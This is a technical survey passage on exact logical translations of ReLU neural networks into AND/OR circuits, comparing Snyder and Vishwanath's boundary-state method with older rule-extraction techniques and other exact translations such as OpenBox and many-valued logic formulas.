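This problem can't arise with one hidden layer, because the μ and τ terms are separate parts of a sum, so the μ that gives the highest value for one τ does so for every τ. Even then, the theorem needs at least one boundary state. A network with the output R(x) + 1 is always True but has no boundary states, so the formula would be an empty OR, which is False.

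Snyder and Vishwanath tested the boundary-state formula on a trained two-input network, and the formula's sign matched the network's output everywhere they checked. The counterexample shows that this match is not guaranteed for other networks.

### A smaller circuit that is still exact

Theorem 1 does not depend on Theorem 2, so the exact circuit exists whether or not Theorem 2 holds. Snyder and Vishwanath's appendix contains a weaker reduction, Proposition 2, which is correct at any depth. It restricts μ to states that occur at some input where the output is at least 0, and τ to states that occur at some input where the output is at most 0.

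The circuit is exact because of the saddle point. If N(x) is at least 0, setting μ to the actual state at x keeps P at or above N(x) for every τ, so the circuit is True. If N(x) is negative, setting τ to the actual state keeps P at or below N(x) for every μ, so the circuit is False.

Nine states occur in the counterexample network. Six of them can be chosen for μ and five for τ, so there are at most 30 inequalities. Theorem 2 used only four, which was too few. Theorem 1 would start with 4,096. For the network with three hidden units, Proposition 2 gives the same six inequalities as before.

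Both reductions require knowing which states occur. Snyder and Vishwanath had no efficient way to work this out from the weights, and they describe it as a particularly difficult open problem.

### What counts as a sub-classifier

The alternating ORs and ANDs form a tree, with the network's label at the top and linear inequalities at the bottom. Every node is True or False for a given input, so each one is a classifier, which we call a sub-classifier. The sub-classifiers at the bottom are the atoms, which Snyder and Vishwanath do not decompose.

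In the network with three hidden units, "x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1" is an atom, and "x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 AND x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1" is the sub-classifier above it. Neither matches a hidden unit. The hidden units switch on at x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and x₃ > 0, and none of these conditions appears in the tree. Similarly, the hidden units in the two-layer network switch at x = 0, 1 and 3, while the atoms of its simplified circuit change at x = 2 and x = 4.

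A unit's switching point affects the label only through its effect on the output, which also depends on the weights and constants of later layers. An atom combines all of these into one inequality about the inputs. A sub-classifier higher up in a deep network's tree can be a complicated function with a bent boundary. It may or may not correspond to a category a person would recognize.

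## What did the AND/OR circuits of trained networks show?

A network's weights determine how large its circuit is and whether a person can recognize any of the sub-classifiers. Snyder and Vishwanath studied circuit size in networks trained on points in a plane, and the meaning of the sub-classifiers in networks trained on images of handwritten digits.

### Nine networks in two dimensions

The first experiments combine three architectures with three artificial datasets. The architectures have three, six and nine hidden layers, with 107, 517 and 1,743 parameters (weights and constants). The datasets consist of points with two coordinates, each labelled True or False. Each dataset after the first is harder than the one before it, because any classifier that is right on the harder dataset is also right on the easier one, apart from scaling and shifting.

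The researchers found the boundary states by running each network on a grid of points and recording which states occurred with both labels. Each cell below gives the number of boundary states, then the total number of states.

| Network | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden layers | 1 of 36 | 10 of 121 | 38 of 247 |
| 6 hidden layers | 2 of 80 | 8 of 166 | 19 of 507 |
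| 9 hidden layers | 2 of 167 | 6 of 622 | 144 of 2,884 |

Larger networks always had more states but often no more boundary states. On the second dataset, going from three hidden layers to nine raised the number of states from 121 to 622, while boundary states fell from 10 to 6. Snyder and Vishwanath concluded that the number of boundary states depends mainly on the data and is close to the minimum needed to separate the two classes.

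The nine-layer network on the third dataset doesn't fit this pattern well, since it had 144 boundary states while the six-layer network had only 19. Nine networks are too few to tell whether it is an exception or whether large networks generally have more boundary states when the data is hard.

Plots of the trained networks suggest why most of the counts are low. The decision boundary can bend only where it meets a line on which a hidden unit switches on or off. These lines rarely crossed each other, and they seemed to lie away from the decision boundary. Lines that don't cross also create fewer states. Twenty lines can divide a plane into as many as 211 regions, but 20 parallel lines create only 21.

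One nine-layer network reduced to an OR of six linear classifiers. The OR is False only where all six are False, so the False region is a convex shape with at most six sides. Each classifier has two weights and a constant, so the circuit needs only 18 numbers.

The figure caption for this network lists "7e5 parameters", or 700,000, but the appendix lists 1,743 for the nine-layer architecture. The caption probably uses the network's VC dimension by mistake, a measure of capacity that the appendix lists as 709,558. The circuit therefore has about a hundredth as many numbers as the network, rather than less than 1/30,000 as many, as the caption would imply.

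### The generalization bound

Snyder and Vishwanath also used the circuits to study why trained networks do well on new data. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in a plane, because lines can produce all eight labelings of three points that aren't on one line, but never all 16 labelings of four points. A family with a low VC dimension can't fit arbitrary labels on a large dataset, so a member that fits the training data well will probably do well on new data from the same source.

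For a logical formula made of inequalities, a 1995 theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum gives the bound

VC dimension ≤ 2k · log₂(8eds).

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, s is the number of distinct inequalities, and e is the constant 2.718. Each layer multiplies the output of the one before, so the inequalities can contain products of several weights, and d is the largest number of factors in such a product. Since s and d are inside the logarithm, they matter much less than k. A thousand times as many inequalities would add only about 10 to the logarithm, while doubling k doubles the bound.

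The circuit can have a much smaller k than the network. If five units in a layer always switch together at the decision boundary, one unit can represent all five. A layer whose units all switch together there drops out completely. For s, the researchers used the square of the number of boundary states, since each inequality pairs a choice of μ with a choice of τ.

The three-layer network on the first dataset has one boundary state, so its decision boundary is a straight line. Two numbers are enough to specify a line in a plane. With k = 2, s = 1 and d = 1, the formula gives 18, which matches the published value. The true VC dimension is 3, so the bound is loose even in the simplest case. The next table compares the circuit bounds with bounds that depend on the architecture alone.

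| Network | Architecture alone | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden layers | 8,400 | 18 | 380 | 1,870 |
| 6 hidden layers | 101,000 | 74 | 252 | 806 |
| 9 hidden layers | 710,000 | 74 | 335 | 22,000 |

To relate these values to the error on new data, Snyder and Vishwanath divide the bound by the number of training examples and take the square root. With 10,000 examples, a bound of 335 gives 0.18. A bound of 710,000 gives 8.4, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The nine-layer network on the third dataset gets 1.5, so its circuit bound would also be useless with this many examples.

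They also compared their measure with three published bounds based on the size of a network's weights and on how far its outputs are from the decision boundary. Their measure was orders of magnitude smaller under all conditions and stayed fairly stable as they added layers. However, it did not detect a spike in capacity that the other measures showed after about 1,000 training steps, and they acknowledged that it may not detect some changes during training.

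The comparison is less favorable than it looks, because a VC bound requires a family of classifiers chosen before training, and the researchers derived each formula from a network they had already trained. They acknowledge that the bound applies to a trained network only if the type of formula is fixed in advance.

If a network has merely memorized its training examples, a family defined after training to contain only that network has a VC dimension of 0, because a single classifier can't give even one point both labels. The network may still fail on new data. A valid bound would have to allow for every formula that training might have produced, and would therefore be larger. As it stands, the measure describes how simple a trained network turned out to be, but guarantees nothing about its errors.

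The count of inequalities also relies on Theorem 2. Where that theorem fails, the formula doesn't compute the network's label, so the formula's capacity isn't the capacity of the network.

### Circuits for handwritten digits

In the second set of experiments, networks had to label the MNIST digits 5 to 9 True and 0 to 4 False. Snyder and Vishwanath had first tried tasks with only a few digits but found the resulting circuits too trivial to be interesting.

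A grid over the inputs is impossible for MNIST because each image has 784 pixels, and even two values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ points. The researchers added a layer of four to six linear units between the pixels and the first hidden layer, and ran the grid over the outputs of these units instead. With ten values per unit, six units give a million points.

The atoms are still linear classifiers of the pixels, but every atom in a circuit has to combine the same four to six patterns of pixel weights. An ordinary MNIST network doesn't have this restriction, and its circuit could be much larger and harder to read.

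To interpret a sub-classifier, the researchers looked at which training images it labeled True. Some sub-classifiers picked out single digits, although the training labels only distinguished 0–4 from 5–9. These categories allow plain-English descriptions of parts of a circuit, but the descriptions are approximate even if the circuit is exact. For example, a sub-classifier that "picks out sevens" may miss some sevens and accept a few other digits.

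One network, with 96% accuracy on training images and 93% on test images, had a strange way of recognizing sevens. Near the end of its circuit is a sub-classifier, here called A, that almost solves the task but misses many sevens. The circuit combines A with two others, B and C. In simplified form, the steps are:

| Sub-classifier | Digits labeled True |
|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 8, 9 and some 7s |
| B | 0 and 7 |
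| A OR B | 0, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| C | everything except 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| (A OR B) AND C | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |

B supplies the missing sevens but also lets in the zeros, which C then removes. A person designing the circuit would have had no obvious reason to include the zeros. Snyder and Vishwanath present this as a case where the steps are interpretable but counterintuitive. Their diagram shows only part of a particularly large circuit, and they say many of the omitted sub-classifiers resemble those shown.

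They had time for 21 runs. Most produced interesting circuits, so they chose examples mainly for fitting cleanly on a page. This favors small circuits, so the examples may be easier to read than typical ones. Unlike in the two-dimensional experiments, almost every run gave a slightly different circuit. A circuit therefore describes one trained network, and another network trained for the same task may reach its labels by different steps.

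### Replacing a faulty part

One of the MNIST networks was badly overfitted. It had nine hidden layers and was trained on only 1,000 images. It classified all of these correctly, but only 78% of the test images. The researchers found a part of its circuit whose role was to exclude fours. This part had memorized the fours in the training data and failed on many new ones, so the network labeled 45% of the test fours True.

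They trained a separate nine-layer network to label fours False and the digits 5 to 9 True, and replaced the faulty part with it. They used no new images, and kept only 30% of the True examples to stop that class from dominating, which left about 250 training images. The replacement cut the share of fours labeled True from 45% to 9% and raised overall test accuracy to 83%.

About a tenth of MNIST images are fours, so the change on fours accounts for roughly 3.6 of the five percentage points. The rest may come from rounding or from other digits that the old part had wrongly excluded. Before the repair, fours caused only about a fifth of the network's test errors, and most of the other errors remained after it.

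The repair supports the plain-English reading of that part. If the part hadn't been responsible for excluding fours, replacing it with a better detector of fours should not have helped with them so much. But this is a single repair, on a network with much room for improvement. A three-layer network trained on 50,000 images reached 94% on images outside its training set. Like MofN's pruned rules, the repaired classifier also gained accuracy by departing from what the network had learned, so it is no longer equivalent to the original network.

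### What a grid can miss

The circuits are only as accurate as the list of boundary states, so we can infer that a circuit can be wrong if the grid missed a state.

The refrigerator network, which outputs True from 3 to 5 degrees, has two boundary states, one below 4 degrees and one above. Suppose the grid consists of 0, 3, 6 and 9 degrees. The network outputs False at 0 and True at 3, so the grid finds the lower boundary state. The network outputs False at both 6 and 9, so the grid misses the upper one. The resulting circuit is just "x ≥ 3", which labels 10 degrees True.

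Comparing this circuit with the network at 6 degrees would reveal the error, but a comparison on the same grid can miss an error. On a grid at −0.5, 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5 degrees, every label is False and there are no boundary states. A circuit that is always False agrees with the network at all four points but is wrong everywhere from 3 to 5.

A finer grid reduces the risk of missing states in two dimensions, where 100 values per coordinate make 10,000 points. In six dimensions, the same spacing requires a trillion points. *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero, 2024) compared sampling with an exact list of the regions that correspond to a network's states. Uniform sampling found the large regions efficiently, but the computation needed to find the small ones grew exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid also misses any state that occurs only outside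 the area it covers.

The MNIST circuits are less certain to be exact than the two-dimensional ones. Their grids cover more dimensions, and their networks have at least three hidden layers, so Theorem 2 could fail for them as well.

### Finding the states without sampling

Later researchers developed exact methods, partly for controlling robots and other machines. A neural barrier function is a network whose output is at least 0 in the region where a controller is supposed to keep the machine. To prove that the machine can't leave this region, a program has to examine every state along the line or surface where the output is 0, and the logical circuit needs these same states.

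*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes a method that still divides the input space into small cubes but calculates a lower and an upper limit for the output over each cube instead of relying on single points. The forward step in Thrun's interval analysis works in much the same way. If both limits are above 0 or both are below, the boundary can't pass through the cube. The method then lists the states that might occur in the remaining cubes and removes those that never meet the boundary. It can't miss a boundary state within the area it covers, but the number of cubes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

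*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) follows the boundary instead of searching the whole space. The program starts from one boundary state, finds the neighboring states that the boundary enters, and continues from those until no new ones appear. If the boundary has several separate parts, such a search needs a starting point on each. For example, the boundary in the refrigerator network consists of two separate points, 3 and 5.

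An exact circuit sometimes needs more than the boundary states. Proposition 2 always gives one, but it needs all the states on each side of the boundary, which programs can also list. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a search through neighboring regions that provably reaches every region inside a convex area. Balestriero's method takes time proportional to the number of inputs and the number of regions, so 784 pixels alone do not make the listing impractical.

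*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) reports experiments in which the number of regions determined the running time, and any network of reasonable size required parallel computing.

Using all the states also makes the circuit larger. For the nine-layer network on the third dataset, the 144 boundary states give 144² = 20,736 pairs of choices. Proposition 2 would give between about 415,000 and 2.3 million pairs, depending on how the 2,884 states divide between the two sides. Many of the inequalities may be duplicates, but a program must generate them before merging them.

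Some networks have too many boundary states for any search. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) gives an exact count for a network with one hidden layer, d inputs and d hidden units. Its decision boundary has 2ᵈ − 2ᵐ flat pieces, where m is the number of hidden units that cannot bring the output to 0 alone. The earlier network R(x₁) + R(x₂) − R(x₃) − 1 has d = 3 and m = 1, because the third unit can only lower an output that starts at −1. The formula gives 8 − 2 = 6, which matches its six boundary states. With d = 20 and m = 10, the boundary would have over a million pieces.

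Training affects how much of this complexity appears in practice. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, counted the flat pieces of decision boundaries exactly, using the fact that a ReLU network is a difference of two convex functions. On one two-dimensional task, ordinary training produced a boundary with 491 pieces. Adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered examples, produced one with 254 pieces, and test accuracy was slightly higher. During training, the number of boundary pieces was largely independent of the network's total number of linear pieces, which supports treating boundary states separately from all other states.

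Snyder and Vishwanath had hoped that people could control the circuit's complexity directly during training. Zhang and colleagues did something similar to reduce the computation needed for verification. They added a penalty to the training objective for nearby boundary points that have different states, using a steep sigmoid in place of each unit's on/off value. The method groups the boundary points into clusters and compares only points in the same cluster, because forcing the whole boundary into similar states could prevent it from bending where the task requires.

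## How much of the AND/OR circuit was already in rule extraction?

The AND/OR circuit appeared more than 30 years after the first rule-extraction papers. Like a layered rule set, it reaches a label through intermediate True/False steps. The paper on the circuit cites nothing that suggests it built on the earlier work.

### What the papers cite

None of the 20 references in the June 2020 version of the circuit paper is about rule extraction. The paper's related-work section covers linear regions (the pieces of the input space on which a network is linear), generalization bounds and network compression. The oldest reference is Goldberg and Jerrum's 1995 theorem, which the paper uses for its capacity bound. The list also omits Ovchinnikov's 2000 theorem, which also yields an OR of ANDs over linear inequalities, so it does not cover all earlier work that resembles the circuit.

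One ingredient appears in the authors' own earlier work on why deep networks do well on new data. Snyder and Vishwanath (2018), in *Sample Compression, Support Vectors, and Generalization in Deep Learning*, wrote a network's output as a sum over paths. Each path runs from one input through one unit in every hidden layer to the output. It contributes the input times the product of the weights along the way, but only if every unit on the path is on. For the network R(x₁) + R(x₂) − R(x₃), where R(z) is max(0, z), the sum is

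σ₁x₁ + σ₂x₂ − σ₃x₃,

where each σ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. This is the net operand with μ and τ both set to the network's actual state. The circuit paper's new step was to let μ and τ vary and take maxima and minima over them. The related-work section of the 2018 paper is again about generalization and compression.

In *Interpretable Factorization for Neural Network ECG Models*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2020) applied the circuit to heart recordings (ECGs). They note that the max-min step for one hidden layer also appears in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper by Liwen Zhang, Gregory Naitzat and Lek-Heng Lim. Tropical geometry is a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition. Again, none of the ECG paper's 14 references is about rule extraction.

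Its goal is still very close to that of rule extraction. Snyder and Vishwanath define interpreting a classifier as finding sets that a person can recognize and combining them with operations such as AND, OR and NOT until the result is close enough to the set of inputs the network labels True. In their example, a recording is normal if it shows no ST elevation and no QT elongation, both of which a cardiologist can check. This is a propositional rule, and "close enough" is a requirement on its fidelity. They add that finding such a combination amounts to fitting a second model, which is what Craven and Shavlik's Trepan does.

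They call their approach "genuinely new" and say it therefore lacks the decades of supporting algorithms that ordinary deep learning has. Their method may well have been new, but researchers had been developing algorithms for the same goal since 1988.

Without a citation, we have no evidence of influence, though the authors may have known about rule extraction. The case for a likeness therefore has to rest on the mathematics. The comparison that follows is our own, as neither group of papers makes it.

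### One unit as an OR of ANDs

Towell and Shavlik's SUBSET first looks for positively weighted inputs that can turn a threshold unit on, then for negatively weighted inputs that can veto them. Let S be any set of positively weighted inputs and T any set of negatively weighted ones. T cancels S if the weights in T, ignoring their minus signs, add up to at least the total weight of S minus the bias. With True/False inputs, the following statement describes the unit exactly:

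The unit is on ⇔ there is a set S of true inputs such that every T that cancels S contains a false input.

"There is a set S" is an OR over all choices of S, and "every T" is an AND over all choices of T. Each direction of the proof takes one step.

1. Suppose the unit is on, and let S be all the positively weighted inputs that are true. The true negatively weighted inputs are too light to cancel S, since the unit would otherwise be off. Any T that does cancel S must therefore contain something else, which is a false input.

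2. Suppose there is an S of the required kind, and let T be all the negatively weighted inputs that are true. T contains no false input, so it can't cancel S. The weight of S minus the weight of T is then above the bias. Any other true input with a positive weight only raises the sum, so the unit is on.

The statement needs no separate condition that S is heavy enough to exceed the bias, because the empty set cancels any S that is too light, and the empty set contains no false input.

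SUBSET lists only minimal vetoes, which is enough because a false input in a minimal veto is also in every larger set that contains that veto. In Towell and Shavlik's pseudocode, a veto must outweigh the excess over the bias, so one that only equals it doesn't count. This matters only when the weighted sum can equal the bias, because the unit is then off but the extracted rule can still apply.

### The same rules from the ReLU formula

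The circuit for a ReLU network with one hidden layer is an OR over μ of an AND over τ. We can compare it with subset search using unit A from earlier, which has a bias of 3, weights of 2 for B, C and D, and a weight of −2 for E.

If x is 1 for True and 0 for False, R(2x − 1) is also 1 for True and 0 for False. Passing each input through such a ReLU unit therefore changes nothing, and unit A gives the same label as the network

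N = 2R(b) + 2R(c) + 2R(d) − 2R(e) − 3.

Here b stands for 2B − 1, and likewise for the other letters, so each lowercase letter is 1 when its input is True and −1 when it is False. (The weighted sum is always even, so it never equals the bias, and it makes no difference that one label uses "above" and the other "at least".)

The circuit has a μ choice for each of B, C and D, and a τ choice for E. The table leaves out rows that differ from a listed row only by swapping B, C and D.

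| Inputs counted by μ | E not counted by τ | E counted by τ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 ≥ 0 | −2e − 3 ≥ 0 | Always False |
| B | 2b − 3 ≥ 0 | 2b − 2e − 3 ≥ 0 | Always False |
| B, C | 2b + 2c − 3 ≥ 0 | 2b + 2c − 2e − 3 ≥ 0 | B AND C AND NOT E |
| B, C, D | 2b + 2c + 2d − 3 ≥ 0 | 2b + 2c + 2d − 2e − 3 ≥ 0 | B AND C AND D |

With the omitted rows included, the OR consists of exactly the four rules that subset search found. The inputs counted by μ correspond to S, and those counted by τ correspond to T. Counting a false input in μ lowers the sum, so a wrong choice can't make the label True. Counting a false input in τ raises the sum, just as a veto that includes a false input fails to turn the unit off.

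Other weights may need a lower value for False before each row matches one of SUBSET's rules. Replacing 2x − 1 with (1 + K)x − K gives 1 for True and −K for False, and with a large enough K, a single false input in S makes its row False. If the weighted sum can equal the bias, the constant also has to be slightly lower. Every threshold unit with True/False inputs is therefore a special case of the ReLU formula, and for a single unit, SUBSET already produced the same ORs and ANDs in 1993.

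The similarity also holds for negative links between layers. In a layered rule set, a hidden unit with a negative link to the next unit appears with a NOT in the next unit's rule. Negating an OR turns it into an AND, since NOT (p OR q) means NOT p AND NOT q. The net operand likewise swaps μ and τ, because −max(p, q) equals min(−p, −q). A second negative link reverses the swap, just as a second NOT cancels the first.

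### Hidden units that pass on amounts

The two approaches differ in how they treat hidden units. A hidden threshold unit outputs only 1 or 0, so the next unit's rule can refer to it by name and a program can search each unit separately. A ReLU unit outputs an amount, and the next layer's result can depend on how large that amount is.

For example, take a network with the output R(x₁) + R(x₂) − 1. Both hidden units are on at (0.3, 0.3) and at (0.8, 0.8), but the output is −0.4 at the first point and 0.6 at the second. The two points therefore get different labels, which no rule based only on which hidden units are on can reproduce. The circuit also uses the units' values, which it combines in the atom "x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1".

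This makes the circuit exact for networks that subset search can't handle, but it requires more computation. Suppose a network has 100 hidden units with 20 incoming links each. A subset search of all 100 units considers at most about 105 million sets of links, because it handles each unit separately. Theorem 1 starts with 4¹⁰⁰ inequalities, or about 10⁶⁰, because it combines the choices for all the units.

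The comparison favors subset search in one respect, because its layered rules still refer to hidden units, while the circuit's atoms refer only to the inputs. Rewriting the layered rules in terms of the inputs can also multiply the number of rules, as it did in DeepRED.

| | Subset search | MofN | AND/OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Named True/False features, such as "A at position −11" | Named True/False features | Half-spaces, each a linear inequality over the inputs |
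| Sub-classifiers | Hidden units and veto conditions | Hidden units | Nodes of a tree, which need not match any hidden unit |
| Exactness | Exact for threshold units if the search is complete, otherwise approximate | Approximate, because it averages weights, deletes links and retrains biases | Exact under Theorem 1, but a shortened circuit can be wrong if a needed state is missing |
| Control of size | Limits on the number of conditions or rules | Clusters of similar weights, with unimportant clusters deleted | Restriction to states that occur, and narrow layers |
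| Source of names | The inputs, and expert rules if the network started from them | The inputs and the expert rules | People who inspect examples after training |
| Cost | Exponential in the number of links per unit | Roughly cubic in the number of links | Exponential in the number of hidden units, or dependent on the number of states that occur |

Subset search thus produces the same logical form as the circuit for a single unit, but the circuit extends this form to continuous inputs and to hidden units whose output can be any non-negative number. NN2Rules, a later method, also handles ReLU outputs exactly, but only for categorical inputs.

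### Counting

A single atom of the circuit can count True/False inputs. For example, the 21-input majority vote is the single half-space x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₁ ≥ 11. MofN's weighted rules are also half-spaces, but MofN replaces them with M-of-N conditions where it can, while the circuit leaves its half-spaces unchanged.

The circuit combines its sub-classifiers using only AND and OR. Suppose a network's label is True when at least five of ten sub-classifiers are True. An M-of-N rule can express this in one line. The circuit needs either a long list of ANDs or layers of intermediate counts, and the reader has to work out that it represents a threshold count.

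SUBSET's lists of rules hid M-of-N patterns in the same way. Towell and Shavlik cite a 1989 study by Fisher and McKusick that found that neural networks learn M-of-N concepts well, so such patterns may also occur in circuits. Someone could search a finished circuit for them and replace each with an M-of-N rule, which would shorten the circuit without changing any label.

A finished circuit can also contain parts that have no effect. Snyder and Vishwanath guarantee that their max-min formula is correct, but not that it is as small as possible. In their ECG experiment, some parts of the formula didn't determine the output for any training example, and they left these parts out of their plots.

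### Where the names come from

The circuit's sub-classifiers have no names, unlike the rules extracted from a KBANN network, even when the circuit is exact. Starting a ReLU network from expert rules would not fully solve this, because the names would apply to hidden units, and the circuit's nodes might not match those units. For the MNIST circuits, the descriptions came from looking at the training images that each sub-classifier labeled True.

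The ECG experiment used a more selective version of this approach. The network labeled single heartbeats as normal or abnormal, using handheld-device recordings from the PhysioNet 2017 Challenge. Each heartbeat had the label of the recording it came from. The network was right 74% of the time, compared with a little over 80% for other models in the challenge at the time, which could use whole recordings, including the time between beats.

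Snyder and Vishwanath decomposed only the last layers of this network and treated the output of an earlier layer with five units as the input. They kept the later layers narrow so that there would be only 10 to 100 linear regions. They also stopped before reaching linear atoms, because a formula made only of linear functions would need too many of them. The parts were therefore smaller neural networks, and at the first level the formula was

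N(x) = min(φ_b(x), φ_c(x), φ_d(x)).

The network labels a heartbeat normal only if all three parts, φ_b, φ_c and φ_d, do. Stopping at these parts is similar to keeping the intermediate concepts in a layered rule set instead of replacing them with conditions on the inputs.

For each heartbeat, the part with the lowest value determines the output. The researchers assigned each heartbeat to that part and plotted each group separately, overlaying thousands of transparent curves colored by label. Judging each part on every input, as they had done with MNIST, would also have been correct, but they found the smaller groups easier to interpret.

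The researchers had mistakenly left out a step that corrects recordings with reversed polarity, so some heartbeats in the data were upside down. When they decomposed φ_d further, one part set the decision boundary for upside-down heartbeats, while another handled the upright ones and some of the remaining upside-down ones. The formula had therefore separated heartbeats by polarity, though not perfectly, even though the training labels contained nothing about it.

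The plots also suggested medical descriptions, such as that, in the group with the upright heartbeats, the network labeled a beat abnormal if its R wave, the main peak, rose too slowly. Snyder and Vishwanath did not turn this description into a rule and count how often it matched the network. They argued that their interpretation was as accurate as the network, but this applies only to the formula of minimums and maximums, not to the words they used for its parts. Even the formula depends on a grid search over only the typical range of the five inputs.

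MofN makes its approximations before anyone reads the rules, so a fidelity score reflects their effect. In the ECG experiment, much of the approximation came afterwards, when people described the parts in words. We could measure the fidelity of a rule such as "IF the R wave takes longer than t to rise THEN abnormal", with a specific value for t, as we would for any other extracted rule.

Snyder and Vishwanath knew of no theory that guarantees the parts will be interpretable. They said the method worked but was "fragile", and they did not consider it ready for clinicians to use directly.

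## What other logical translations of networks exist?

Researchers have also translated ReLU networks into lists of linear classifiers, decision graphs, and formulas in a logic with more than two truth values. Like the AND/OR circuit, these translations give the network's label for every real-valued input. Other translations are exact only for categorical inputs (NN2Rules), only for True/False inputs, or only for altered copies of a single example.

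### One linear classifier per region

Once every hidden unit in a ReLU network is fixed as on or off, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) used this fact in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* to turn a network into a list of linear classifiers, each with the region of inputs where it applies. Their method, OpenBox, runs the training examples through the network and records which hidden units are on. For each on/off pattern it finds, it works out the linear classifier and the inequalities that define the region. For ReLU units, one inequality per hidden unit is enough. Chu and colleagues proved that each region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents.

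For the refrigerator network, whose hidden units both switch at 4 degrees, OpenBox would give

(x ≤ 4 AND x ≥ 3) OR (x > 4 AND x ≤ 5).

The conditions x ≤ 4 and x > 4 determine which classifier applies. Without them, the statement would be "x ≥ 3 OR x ≤ 5", which is true for every x. The AND/OR circuit joins the same two classifiers with AND, so it works without the region conditions.

OpenBox's longer description makes single decisions easier to explain, because exactly one classifier applies to each input and one weighted sum accounts for the answer. The description also reproduces the network's numerical output, not just the label.

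Chu and colleagues tested the method on points in a plane and on two pairs of clothing types from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images. They trained a second version of each network with constraints that favored non-negative weights and set many weights to zero.

| Task | Hidden units | Possible states | States found | States found with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
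| Ankle boots or bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats or pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

The constraints barely affected accuracy. On coats and pullovers, the ordinary network classified 86.8% of test images correctly, the constrained network 86.7%, and a single linear classifier 83.9%. The constrained network's pixel weights were easier to recognize, highlighting the collar and front of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover.

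The list covers only states that the training examples reach. If a new example produces a new state, the program can add its classifier, so the explanation of any particular input is always exact. But once updates stop, the list can miss regions, just as a grid can. Because the list doesn't have to include every state, building it takes time proportional to the number of training examples times the number of inputs, rather than the exponential time needed to list them all.

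Chu and colleagues also plotted the regions that contained examples of both classes and showed that the classifiers of these regions together form the decision boundary. The states in these regions are boundary states, the kind that Snyder and Vishwanath used two years later to shorten their circuit.

### A graph of linear tests

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) arranges the regions in a decision graph called a typed affine decision structure. Each internal node tests a linear inequality, and each leaf contains a formula for the output. For every real input, the tests lead to a leaf whose formula gives exactly the network's output.

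The running example is a network that computes the distance between two numbers, |x − y|, as R(x − y) + R(y − x), where R is the ReLU function. The program goes through the units one at a time.

1. The first node tests whether the first unit is on, which means x − y ≥ 0.

2. If it is, the second unit outputs 0, and the leaf is x − y.

3. If it isn't, y − x must be positive, so a test of the second unit could have only one result. The program deletes this test, and the leaf is y − x.

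Suppose the label is True when the two numbers differ by at least 0.5. Each leaf then becomes one more test, and the graph amounts to

(x − y ≥ 0 AND x − y ≥ 0.5) OR (x − y < 0 AND y − x ≥ 0.5).

The AND/OR circuit for the same network is "x − y ≥ 0.5 OR y − x ≥ 0.5". The circuit leaves out the first test, which the graph needs to choose a branch.

In a deeper network, the inequality for a later unit depends on which earlier units are on, so the same unit can appear in many places in the graph, with a different test in each. The graph can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the network. The program shrinks it by deleting tests whose results follow from earlier ones and by merging nodes that compute the same function.

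The main advantage of these graphs is that people can calculate with them. Subtracting one network's graph from another's gives a third graph, which contains the exact difference between the two networks' outputs for every input. If the difference is 0 everywhere, the networks are equivalent. Otherwise, the graph shows where they disagree and by how much. A variation finds every input on which they differ by more than a chosen amount.

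Schlüter and colleagues trained two networks of the same size, with different training settings, to output about 1 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) of a square and about 0 at the other two corners. The graph of their difference was roughly twice as large as the graph of either network. The networks disagreed most in the middle of the square, far from the four points where the task specified an answer.

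The same subtraction could in principle measure the fidelity of extracted rules without sampling, as long as the rules use linear conditions. It would show everywhere the rules and the network disagree, instead of giving a percentage from test examples. Comparing two graphs takes at most quadratic time in the number of regions, but that number can be exponential in the number of hidden units. Even the tiny corner task needed a trained network much larger than the two-unit one, because training failed on networks substantially smaller than the one used. Schlüter and colleagues say that for handwritten digits, the method needs special measures to handle the number of inputs.

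### Truth values between 0 and 1

The translations so far turn amounts into True or False by testing inequalities. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, instead use Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

NOT x = 1 − x

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)

x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1).

If x and y are each 0 or 1, ⊕ is OR and ⊙ is AND. A ReLU unit computes ⊙ when both its weights are 1 and its constant is −1.

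Zhang and Bölcskei proved that for every ReLU network with integer weights and biases whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1, some formula in this logic gives exactly the same output for every input in that range. Conversely, every formula can be computed by a network of this kind.

To extract a formula, the program first replaces each ReLU with units whose output is limited to between 0 and 1, written clip(z). For example, a ReLU whose input z never exceeds 3 becomes clip(z) + clip(z − 1) + clip(z − 2). The program then finds a formula for each clipped unit and substitutes the formulas into each other, layer by layer.

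The second step removes one input at a time. For an input x with a positive weight, it uses the identity

clip(z) = (clip(z − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(z − x + 1).

Zhang and Bölcskei demonstrate it on the unit clip(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

1. Remove x₁. What remains is x₃ − x₂ − 1, which is never above 0, so its clipped value is always 0. Since 0 ⊕ x₁ is x₁, the unit equals x₁ ⊙ clip(x₃ − x₂).

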